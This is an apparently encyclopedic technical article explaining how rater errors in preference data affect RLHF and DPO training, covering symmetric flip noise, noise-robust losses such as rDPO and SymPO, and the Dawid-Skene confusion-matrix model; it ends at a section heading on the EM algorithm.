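# Models of Rater Error in AI Alignment Feedback

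## How ratings train a language model and what counts as a rater error

A model of rater error is a mathematical description of the errors that people and programs make when they judge an AI system's answers. Developers use these judgements for alignment, which means making a system behave as its designers or users intend. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of documents. This makes it knowledgeable and fluent but does little to make its answers helpful or truthful. Later, in post-training, raters compare the model's answers, and developers use their choices to train it further. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

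According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the basic reason for collecting ratings is that developers have no precise formula for what people want from an answer, so they optimize against recorded preferences instead. When a program can check an answer against a known solution, as with some mathematical problems, developers can reward correctness directly, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes. For open-ended tasks, the same paper describes ratings made by a language model, which scores each answer against a list of criteria called a rubric. Human ratings also remain in wide use. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that most providers depend heavily on RLHF and disclose little about how they do it.

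Raters may be crowdworkers paid by the task, contractors, subject experts, ordinary users or language models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). ChatGPT's users act as raters when it shows them two answers side by side. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* includes this screen among several used for rating.

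### One comparison, from the screen to the model

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a test set for reward models, includes two answers to the question of what Schrödinger's cat illustrates: a short one that correctly names quantum superposition, and a longer one that adds a remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics but wrongly names quantum entanglement. Pairing a short correct answer with a long one that hides an error is useful for studying rater error because a rater can choose the wrong answer for many different reasons.

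People can mistake length for quality. The human evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) took dense text and many references as signs of quality and missed factual errors.

Raters see the prompt and the answers on a screen. For InstructGPT, they ranked between four and nine answers at a time. Ranking four answers produced 6 pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine produced 36. Raters for early versions of Anthropic's Claude used an eight-point scale that didn't allow ties, though other screens do. Lambert notes that almost everyone reduces the result to one chosen and one rejected answer before training. If the rater overlooks the wrong word and picks the long answer, the training data records the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but not why the rater chose or how confident they were.

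Developers then fit a reward model to thousands of these records. The usual assumption about how scores relate to choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $r_a$ and $r_b$ for the scores of answers $a$ and $b$. The probability that a rater prefers $a$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Let the short answer score 2 and the long answer 1. The difference is 1, $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 gives 0.73. Raters should pick the short answer 73% of the time and the long one 27%. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Adding ten points to both scores changes nothing, which is why comparisons can reveal only differences between scores, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

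The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer has been changed to output a single number. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ averaged over the data. Each label pushes the chosen answer's score up relative to the other's, with a strength equal to one minus the probability the reward model gave that label. If the short answer scores 2 and the long answer scores 1, a label for the short answer pushes with strength 0.27 and a label for the long answer, which the model considered less likely, pushes with strength 0.73. One mistaken label for the long answer can therefore outweigh two correct labels for the short one. The pushes balance when 27% of the labels on the pair favour the long answer.

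In the last step the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of answers that score well. A penalty holds the model near its starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model it started from. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the two models' answer probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for that difference. The exact solution multiplies each answer's probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one.

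That exponential magnifies small errors in the scores. One reward model that Liu, Yao and colleagues tested gave the short correct answer about the cat 4.48 and the long wrong one 4.66. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that 0.18 difference means a 54.5% preference for the long answer. But with $\beta$ at 0.1, the exact solution multiplies the odds of the long answer against the short one by $e^{1.8}$, or about six.

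Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the exact solution around to express an answer's score through the language model's own probabilities: $\beta \log \big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that the developers can minimize directly on the comparisons:

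$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}}|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}}|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}}|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}}|x)}\right)$$

DPO removes a stage of training but keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption about raters. Each comparison directly trains the language model to raise the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, so a wrong label about the cat trains it to favor the wrong answer.

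### Why two labels on the same item can differ

The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and the reward model that Ouyang and colleagues fitted to their choices predicted 72.4% of those choices. The remaining quarter or so does not measure the raters' error rate.

Some of the variation in ratings is due to chance. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, raters choose the long answer 27% of the time even when the short one scores a full point higher, and this can happen without anyone misreading anything. The same person can also choose differently on different days. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied how ChatGPT users react to answers that draw on their personal details. Ten raters judged 75 pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called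 one answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The formula predicts this pattern, since a smaller difference in scores brings the odds closer to even. If all pairs had equal odds and ties never occurred, a 68% repeat rate would mean that raters picked the answer they generally favoured 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). However, ten people is a small sample, and some of the changed choices may have been slips.

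An error, by contrast, is a departure from a stated criterion. If the instructions ask for the more accurate answer, a rater who picks the one about entanglement has made an error, even if the choice was sincere. Not knowing enough physics can cause this error. It can also come from carelessness, a misread instruction or a fault in the rating screen, all of which *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) counts as annotation error.

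Raters also have different tastes. If the instructions ask only which answer they prefer, one may choose a long explanation and another a short one, and neither is wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Diverging Preferences* that differences in taste or unclear prompts contributed to over 75% of the disagreements they studied in two datasets.

Anonymous labels do not show which of these causes is at work. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved this for forced choices between two answers in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*. An even split is equally consistent with every rater choosing at random, with two equal camps holding settled, opposing views, and with raters having no view but being forced to choose. Asking each rater the same question twice separates the first two cases. Raters who choose at random contradict themselves half the time, while raters with settled views never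 do, even though two raters picked at random disagree half the time in both cases. The gap between how often raters disagree with each other and how often they contradict themselves measures how much of the split is lasting. Raters with no view can be identified only if they are allowed to decline.

Repeating a question, however, cannot distinguish a consistent mistake from a consistent preference. A rater who never notices the word "entanglement" will pick the long answer every time, and so will a rater who notices it but prefers long answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about the word "helpful". A rater who always takes it to mean "informative" will pass any test of consistency, even if the designers meant something else. Calling a consistent choice an error requires a criterion and some independent knowledge of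 which answer meets it.

### True labels and gold items

The true label of an item is the judgement that is correct by the stated criterion. If the criterion is accuracy, the true label for the cat comparison is the short answer, even if every rater picks the long one. A majority vote is an estimate of the true label and can be wrong.

What counts as a rater error depends on who sets the criterion. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles that raters can play. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide, and the designers can then overrule them. They may supply evidence about something outside themselves, such as whether a statement is true or what a community finds offensive, and they can be mistaken about it. Or they may decide with some authority, as representatives of the public. Their verdict then helps set the standard,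 so there may be no prior true label for them to miss.

The criterion can change even within one project. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to put helpfulness to the user first when they collected training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A label that favoured a helpful but risky answer could be correct in the training data but an error in the final evaluation. A rater's accuracy is therefore measured against a particular criterion and may not carry over to another.

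A gold item is one whose true label the developers know from a source other than the raters they are testing. The source can be automatic tests for code or a worked solution for mathematics. Developers can also create a known error by altering a correct answer. For the general-knowledge part of *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues had a language model insert factual errors into answers, then had people confirm that the original was right and the altered version wrong. Developers also commonly use their own labels. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes how InstructGPT's developers screened candidate raters partly by their agreement with the researchers. Such labels are correct by definition when the raters' task is to extend the researchers' judgement, but on a question of fact they are only as reliable as the researchers, who may share the raters' mistakes on difficult material.

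### What an error can depend on

An error structure is a statement of what the chance of an error depends on. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow the idea from survey research and psychological testing, where a recorded answer is the sum of a true value and an error. In their basic version the error has three parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{item} + \text{rater} + \text{occasion}$$

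Rating errors can come from the item, the rater or the occasion. The sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" is hard for anyone to label because it could mean that either the bird or the cage can talk. If one rater marks a true claim about vitamin D as true on two occasions and another marks it false on both, the difference comes from the raters, perhaps from their medical knowledge. If a rater gets a claim about Venus right once and wrong the next time, the error comes from the occasion, for example because the rater was tired or the room was noisy. Chew and colleagues found evidence of all three sources in a dataset where raters judged how one sentence bears on another.

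Comparisons of answers call for a few more distinctions. The cat example can illustrate each of them.

| The chance of error depends on | Example with the short and the long answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing (symmetric noise) | Every label has the same chance of flipping |
| The rater | A physicist notices the wrong word more often than a layperson |
| The true label | A rater who mostly picks the answer on the left errs mainly when the better one is on the right |
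| The item | One wrong word in a fluent sentence escapes raters who would catch an obvious blunder |
| The content | A rater who leans toward length errs when the long answer is the faulty one |
| The other raters | Several copies of one language model, used as raters, overlook the same word |

These can occur together. A layperson may prefer longer answers only when the physics is too hard to check, an error that involves the rater, the item and the content.

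The pattern of rater errors matters because two sets of ratings with the same error rate can train very different reward models. Suppose 1,000 comparisons have one label each, and 200 of the labels are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, the better answer still wins 80% of the labels on every kind of item, and a reward model fitted by Bradley-Terry scores it higher by the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2, about 1.4 points. If all 200 errors instead fall on 250 items where the long answer hides a fault, the other 750 labels are correct, but the faulty answer wins 80% of the labels on those 250 items. A reward model that can distinguish these items from the rest will score the faulty answer 1.4 points higher, and more labels of the same kind would only reinforce the wrong ranking.

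## Symmetric noise, in which every label is equally likely to be flipped

Symmetric noise is the simplest model of rater error. A rater reaches a judgement, but with probability $\varepsilon$, called the flip rate, the opposite judgement ends up in the data, as though the rater had clicked the wrong button. The flip rate is the same for every rater, item and true label.

Let $p$ be the probability that a rater would prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$ if there were no flips. The data show $a$ if the rater preferred $a$ and no flip occurred, or if the rater preferred $b$ and a flip did occur. The observed probability is therefore

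$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

In the Schrödinger's cat example, raters picked the short correct answer 73% of the time. A flip rate of 10% lowers that to 68%, a rate of 25% to 62%, and a rate of 40% to 55%.

### Why flips cost data but keep the majority

Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula gives

$$q - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

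When $\varepsilon$ is below one half, $q$ and $p$ fall on the same side of one half, so the answer that would win most of the labels without flips still wins most of them with flips, and enough labels will reveal which one it is. At exactly one half the labels carry no information, and above one half most labels favor the other answer.

Developers cannot tell from the ratings alone whether the flip rate is above or below 50%. A flip rate of 20% produces the same data as a flip rate of 80% among raters with exactly opposite preferences. Developers have to assume that their raters are right more often than wrong, or check this on items whose correct labels are known.

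Flips make the majority harder to detect. A flip rate of $\varepsilon$ multiplies the majority's expected lead by $1-2\varepsilon$, while the random variation in the count stays about the same. The number of labels needed to detect a lead is proportional to the inverse square of the lead, so developers need roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels. That is about 1.56 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 4 times as many at 25% and 25 times as many at 40%.

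With 100 labels and no flips, the short answer about the cat has an expected lead of 46 labels, and the actual lead typically varies by about 9. With 40% flips, the expected lead drops to 9 labels and the actual lead varies by about 10, so the short answer ties or loses roughly one time in five. At the same flip rate, 2,500 labels give an expected lead of about 230, and the actual lead typically varies by 50, so a wrong majority is very unlikely.

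Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derived the same factor for a version of DPO that corrects for flipped labels. They proved this for a simplified language model in which only the last layer is trained, assuming that the answers in the data vary enough to show the effect of every feature.

### Why an uncorrected Bradley-Terry fit is misspecified

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of a preference, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, equal the difference between the two scores. Log-odds therefore add up along a chain, so if B leads M by two points and M leads W by two points, B leads W by four. Once labels are flipped, the observed log-odds no longer add up. At a flip rate of 10%, a true lead of two points produces observed log-odds of 1.42, and a true lead of four points produces 2.05 instead of the 2.83 that adding would give. The observed log-odds never exceed $\log(0.9/0.1)$,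 or 2.2, however large the true lead. No set of scores can match all three comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry model without a correction is misspecified, meaning it cannot describe the data exactly even with unlimited labels.

Symmetric noise can change the ranking of answers that nobody compared directly. Suppose answers W, M, B and A have true scores of 0, 2, 4 and 4.5. Raters compare M with W, B with M, and A with W, and 10% of their labels are flipped. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to unlimited labels gives M a score of 1.42, B a score of 2.83 and A a score of 2.10, measured from W. The fit ranks B above A because the noise shrinks A's large lead over W more than the two smaller leads that connect B to W. This happens even though the better answer in each compared pair still wins most of the labels. Reward models have to score new answers that no rater has seen, so they depend on such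 indirect comparisons.

### Building the flip rate into the loss

One remedy is to fit $q$ to the data instead of $p$. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, did this when they trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds over each comparison. The reward model assumed a 10% chance that a person answered uniformly at random. Since a random answer is right half the time, this amounts to a flip rate of 5%:

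$$q = 0.05 + 0.9\,p$$

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" assumes that raters respond at random 10% of the time, because people have a constant chance of making a mistake, even when one clip is far better than the other. Under the plain Bradley-Terry model, a clip whose reward is five points higher should lose only 0.7% of comparisons. With the allowance for random responses, it should lose 5.6%.

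Allowing for flips also limits the damage from a single bad label. If a reward model scores the rejected answer five points higher than the chosen one, the ordinary loss pushes the scores towards the label with a strength of 0.99. With a 5% flip rate built in, the strength falls to 0.11, because a flip is now a likely explanation for such a surprising label.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that Christiano and colleagues did not explain how they chose 10%, and instead fits the chance of a random response to data. *B-Pref* (2021), a set of tests for learning from comparisons, imitates human mistakes with simulated raters that reverse their preference with probability $\varepsilon$. These raters can also have other failings, such as paying too much attention to the end of a clip.

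For language models, the first widely used correction was conservative DPO, or cDPO, which Chowdhury and colleagues trace to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell. Write $L(a)$ for the DPO loss when the label favours $a$, and $L(b)$ for the loss when it favours $b$. For a recorded label of $a$, cDPO uses

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,L(a) + \varepsilon\,L(b)$$

cDPO is a form of label smoothing, a common technique that treats each label as nearly certain instead of certain. It keeps the model from becoming overconfident, but it doesn't undo the flips. Suppose that every rater would prefer $a$, and that 10% of labels flip. Then 90% of the labels favour $a$, and ordinary DPO fits that 90%. cDPO mixes in another 10% of reversed labels and fits 82%, which is further from the correct 100%.

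Robust DPO, or rDPO, is the correction that Chowdhury and colleagues proposed. They looked for a loss $\hat{L}$ that can be computed from the recorded labels but equals the loss on the unflipped labels on average. That gives two equations, one for each possible unflipped label:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\hat{L}(a) + \varepsilon\,\hat{L}(b) = L(a)$$

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\hat{L}(b) + \varepsilon\,\hat{L}(a) = L(b)$$

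Multiplying the first equation by $1-\varepsilon$ and the second by $\varepsilon$, and then subtracting, removes $\hat{L}(b)$. The factor left in front of $\hat{L}(a)$ is $(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2$, which equals $1-2\varepsilon$. The result is

$$\hat{L}(a) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(a) - \varepsilon\,L(b)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The rDPO formula resembles cDPO's, except that it subtracts some of the opposite label's loss instead of adding it.

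Suppose that the short answer about the cat scores 2, the long one scores 1, and each label has a 10% chance of being flipped. The ordinary loss is 0.313 for a label that favours the short answer and 1.313 for a label that favours the long one. rDPO changes these to 0.188 and 1.438. If the unflipped label favours the short answer, the average rDPO loss is 0.9 × 0.188 + 0.1 × 1.438, which is 0.313, the same as the ordinary loss without flips. With flips, the ordinary loss would average 0.413.

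Chowdhury and colleagues also object to Christiano and colleagues' method of fitting $q$ directly, because its loss does not average out to the loss on unflipped labels. But if the flip rate is correct and the data are plentiful, the best fit to $q$ still implies the true $p$.

A drawback of the subtraction in rDPO is that the loss on a label keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in it, whereas the ordinary loss levels off near zero. For each unit increase in the label's log-odds, the rDPO loss falls by at least $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 0.125 at a flip rate of 10% and 2 at 40%. A model that can memorize individual labels can therefore keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident in all of them, including the flipped ones. The proof rules this out by limiting the size of the model's parameters.

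Developers also need to know the flip rate. Chowdhury and colleagues treat it as known in their proofs and suggest choosing it in practice by testing several values on held-out data. They tried rates from 10% to 40% on a set of conversations that Anthropic had collected, and 10% worked best.

### Losses that do not need the flip rate

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, avoided this requirement with a different kind of loss function. Let $z$ be the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one. A loss $\ell$ is symmetric if the losses for a label and its opposite always add up to the same constant:

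$$\ell(z) + \ell(-z) = K$$

With symmetric noise, the average loss is then

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-z) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon K$$

If a loss's values for the two possible labels always add up to the same constant, symmetric noise only multiplies the expected loss by a positive number and adds a constant, as long as the flip probability $\varepsilon$ is below one half. The same scores then give the lowest expected loss with or without noise, so developers don't need to know $\varepsilon$. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss doesn't meet this condition. Its values for the two labels add up to 1.39 when the scores are equal and to 5.01 when they differ by five points.

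One symmetric loss is the sigmoid loss, $\ell(z) = 1/(1+e^{z})$, whose values at $z$ and $-z$ add up to 1. Another is the ramp loss, which falls in a straight line between two flat sections. Symmetric preference optimization (SymPO) applies a symmetric loss to the scores that DPO derives from the language model's probabilities. Robust preference optimization (ROPO), an earlier method, adds the sigmoid loss to the ordinary loss. In the setting Nishimori and colleagues used, the sigmoid loss has 14 times the weight of the ordinary one. ROPO also filters out suspect labels and generates new answers to compare.

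The following table compares the losses on the cat example when the short answer leads by one point and the flip rate is 10%. The last column gives the share of labels that must favour the short answer for its lead to stay at one point. The actual share, with flips included, is 68%.

| Loss | Push from a label for the short answer | Push from a label for the long answer | Share at which the pushes balance |
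|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry or DPO | 0.27 | 0.73 | 73% |
| Fitting $q$ directly | 0.23 | 0.50 | 68% |
| cDPO | 0.17 | 0.63 | 79% |
| rDPO | 0.39 | 0.86 | 68% |
| Sigmoid loss | 0.20 | 0.20 | 50% |

Fitting $q$ directly and rDPO both recover the correct lead. Ordinary DPO and cDPO converge to a lead that is too small. With the sigmoid loss, any majority for the short answer causes its lead to grow until something else in training stops it.

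Symmetric losses recover which answer is better, but not by how much. An answer that wins 55% of its comparisons and one that wins 95% both end up with as large a lead as training allows. The size of the lead matters because it determines how strongly training favours one answer over another. Nishimori and colleagues proved that, given unlimited data in which every pair of answers can appear, a correct ranking is enough to make the trained model better on average than the model it started from, though it could still be far from the best one available.

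### When the error rate depends on the true label

A rater who tends to click the answer on the left might be wrong 25% of the time when the better answer is on the right, but only 5% of the time when it is on the left. The error rate then depends on the true label, so the noise isn't symmetric. Nishimori and colleagues argue that developers can treat it as symmetric anyway.

Their argument relies on the fact that training uses only the difference between two scores. This difference is antisymmetric, meaning that swapping the answers reverses its sign. Swapping both the answers and the label leaves the loss unchanged. Imagine doing this to a random half of the items. The better answer is now on the left half the time, and the average error rate is the same on both sides:

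$$\pi\,\varepsilon_{\text{left}} + (1-\pi)\,\varepsilon_{\text{right}}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of items that originally had the better answer on the left, and each of the two error rates applies when the better answer is on the corresponding side. If $\pi$ is one half, the rater who favours the left has an average error rate of 15%. By the lemma, training on the original labels is equivalent to training on labels with 15% symmetric noise.

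The formal version requires antisymmetric scores and two error rates that are each below one half and depend only on the true label. The proof in the appendix shows that the average error rate is equal on both sides after the swap. Full equivalence also requires the rate to be equal for every kind of pair, which the proof doesn't establish. That condition holds if the chance that the better answer is on the left doesn't depend on the content of the answers, and developers can ensure this by placing the answers at random.

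The lemma can fail if answers are not placed at random. Suppose the screen always shows a newer model's answer on the left and an older model's on the right. On one item, raters who made no errors would pick the newer model's answer 40% of the time. If raters choose the wrong side 5% of the time when they prefer the newer model's answer and 25% of the time when they prefer the older one's, the newer model's answer wins 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.25, or 53%, of the recorded labels. The errors reverse the majority even though both error rates are well below one half.

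Nishimori and colleagues give the example of a rater who always prefers answers from GPT-4 to answers from the older GPT-3.5, whatever their quality. They assign this rater error rates of 0 and 1. But a rate of 1 exceeds the limit of one half in their lemma, so the lemma does not cover the example.

Random placement doesn't solve the problem either. The rater is wrong on every item where GPT-3.5 gives the better answer, and right on the rest. If GPT-3.5 gives the better answer on 20% of the items, the errors are split evenly between left and right and look like symmetric noise with a flip rate of 20%. But more labels from this rater only add to the evidence for the worse answers on those items. The error depends on which model wrote the answer, so it is closer to a content bias than to a habit of clicking on one side.

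Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out errors that vary from item to item, such as more frequent mistakes when the answers are similar. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a loss that gives each item its own flip rate.

### Training on labels flipped at random

Researchers can test these methods by randomly flipping a known share of the labels in a set of comparisons and training a model on the result. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) did this for summaries of Reddit posts and for helpful dialogue. A large reward model supplied the true labels, so the researchers knew the exact error rate. They trained a smaller language model with DPO at error rates from 5% to 50%, then measured how often the reward model preferred the trained model's answers to those of the model before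 DPO.

As the error rate rose, performance fell slowly at first and then quickly. Below a 30% error rate, ten more percentage points of error lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45%, where the win rate stayed above one half, but did harm at 50%. This roughly matches the formula for how much data is needed relative to error-free labels. That multiple rises from 1.56 to 2.8 as the flip rate goes from 10% to 20%, but from 25 to 100 as it goes from 40% to 45%.

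In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a reward model that learns from ratings on a seven-level scale, from much worse to much better. They replaced a share of the labels with randomly drawn levels. This is milder than flipping the labels, because only three of the seven levels reverse a given preference and one turns it into a tie. Replacing 25% of the labels therefore reverses about 11% of the preferences, and replacing 50% reverses about 21%.

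| Labels replaced | Preferences reversed (approximate) | Accuracy on RewardBench | Accuracy on RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

With 25% of the labels replaced, accuracy fell by almost four points on RewardBench, another test set for reward models. Afsharrad and colleagues' claim that performance at 25% matches the model trained on the original labels is therefore true on RM-Bench but not on RewardBench. Small differences between these runs may be due to chance, since accuracy on the reasoning part of RewardBench was higher with three quarters of the labels replaced (72.4%) than with half replaced (61.9%).

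The evidence on rDPO is mixed. Its best result comes from an experiment in which Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write positive film reviews. They used an automatic classifier to score how positive each review was, kept only pairs with a clear difference, and then flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 training steps, rDPO reached an average score of 0.99, the same as DPO trained without flips. On the flipped labels, ordinary DPO reached 0.88 and cDPO 0.83. When they trained a separate reward model instead, the rDPO correction raised the final score from 0.78 to 0.94, and the cDPO correction raised it to 0.87.

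*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a smaller benefit. It measures how often each method's answers beat those of a model trained with DPO on the original labels, so 50% would mean equal quality. With 10% to 30% of the labels flipped, DPO averaged 40.7%, rDPO 45.3% and cDPO 36.8%.

Nishimori and colleagues found no benefit. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on 20,000 comparisons from each of two datasets, and GPT-4o-mini judged its answers against reference answers.

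| Win rate against reference answers | Anthropic data, no added flips | Anthropic data, 40% flipped | UltraFeedback data, no added flips | UltraFeedback data, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| cDPO | 84.3% | 79.7% | 60.2% | 54.4% |
| rDPO | 84.4% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| ROPO (loss only) | 86.3% | 81.2% | 62.9% | 58.4% |
| SymPO with sigmoid loss | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

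The rDPO runs may have used the wrong loss. The appendix formula adds the opposite label's loss where rDPO should subtract it, which makes it a rescaled version of cDPO. The printed cDPO formula is also wrong and would have trained the model to prefer the rejected answers. The high win rates show that the cDPO code did not follow it, so the rDPO code may be correct too.

Another explanation is that these datasets already contained errors before the researchers added flips. If 20% of the original labels were wrong at random, flipping a random 20% of all labels would leave 32% wrong. But the researchers set rDPO to correct only for the flips they had added. In the film review experiment, the classifier defined the true labels, so the added flips were the only errors.

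The sigmoid loss did better than DPO in every comparison, but part of its advantage is unrelated to the added flips. On the UltraFeedback data, it was three points ahead without them. With 40% flips added, DPO fell 4.8 points and the sigmoid loss fell 2.6. The difference was clearer in a simpler test, where a reward model learned from 10,000 comparisons to give higher scores to images of larger handwritten digits. With 30% of the labels flipped, its accuracy was 66.2% with the ordinary loss and 80.9% with the sigmoid loss.

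*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* instead tries to detect flipped labels, giving less weight to those that conflict with the model's own scores. With 10% of its training labels flipped, the method had a 53.4% win rate against DPO trained on the original labels. With 30% flipped, the win rate was 55.1%. Since the DPO model's training data had no added flips, the method must do more than remove them. It may also reduce the effect of errors already in the data. At most half of the labels it flags are flipped, so it reduces their weight instead of reversing them.

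Gao and colleagues tried a filter that removes pairs whose answers have similar scores. It did not help with random flips, which are just as common among pairs with very different scores, so the share of wrong labels stayed the same however many pairs the filter removed. The filter did help with two other kinds of error, both more common when the answers are close in quality.

Without filtering, all three kinds of error did about the same harm at the same error rate. Gao and colleagues conclude that the rate of errors matters more than their type. But all three kinds leave the better answer more likely to win each comparison, which is what makes symmetric noise relatively harmless. The experiment did not include raters who consistently favour the worse answer on some items.

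## The Dawid-Skene model, which gives each rater a confusion matrix

Symmetric noise gives every rater the same flip rate. In practice, some raters are more careful or better informed than others, and many make one kind of mistake far more often than another. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a model that allows for both. They wanted to estimate each doctor's error rates in compiling patient records, even though the correct entries often can't be known.

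Their data covered 45 patients. Five anaesthetists read a standard form about each patient's health and rated the patient's fitness for a general anaesthetic on a scale from 1 to 4. The first anaesthetist rated every form three times, some weeks apart, for a total of 315 ratings. In the full table, which Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues (2004) reprint in *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data*, all seven ratings agree for only 16 of the 45 patients, and the first anaesthetist gave inconsistent ratings to 13.

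### Hidden true labels and confusion matrices

The model assumes that each item has one unobserved true label out of $K$ possible labels. The class frequency $\pi_k$ is the share of items whose true label is $k$. Each rater $j$ has a confusion matrix whose entry $\theta^{(j)}_{kl}$ is the probability that the rater reports label $l$ when the true label is $k$. Each row sums to one, and the diagonal entries are the probabilities of a correct report.

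The model also assumes conditional independence: once the true label is given, one rater's error says nothing about another's. The probability of all the ratings $y_1, \dots, y_J$ on one item is then

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_J) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \prod_{j=1}^{J} \theta^{(j)}_{k,\,y_j}$$

The product is the chance of these ratings if the true label is $k$, and the sum runs over the possible true labels because the true one is not observed.

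Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings*, fitted a version of the model to the anaesthetists' ratings. For patients whose true category was 1, they estimated that the first anaesthetist reports 1 with probability 0.86, 2 with probability 0.10, and 3 or 4 with probability 0.02 each. For all five raters, they found that most errors were one category away from the true one.

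Symmetric noise is the special case with two labels and the same matrix for every rater, with $1-\varepsilon$ on the diagonal and $\varepsilon$ elsewhere. If the labels are "left is better" and "right is better", the matrix for the rater described earlier who tends to click on the left has rows (0.95, 0.05) and (0.25, 0.75).

A rater has the same error probabilities on every item with the same true label, so the model leaves out item difficulty. It also assumes that each item has a single true label.

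### Why an outvoted rater can be right

If developers knew the confusion matrices, they could use Bayes' rule to work out the probability of each true label. Suppose two labels, A and B, are equally common, and three raters have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 on both. The first rater reports A and the other two report B.

If A is the true label, the first rater is right and the others are wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4. If B is the true label, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6. The odds in favour of A are

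$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^2 = 9 \times \left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^2 = 4$$

The first rater is therefore right with probability 0.8, despite being outvoted two to one. B would become the more likely label only if at least six raters with an accuracy of 0.6 all chose it over the first rater's label.

Majority voting among these three raters is right 79% of the time, which is worse than using the first rater alone. Weighting the votes correctly raises this to 90%, because the first rater's label then always decides the outcome. The two weaker raters still affect how certain the result is. When all three agree, they are right 95% of the time.

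### The two steps of the EM algorithm

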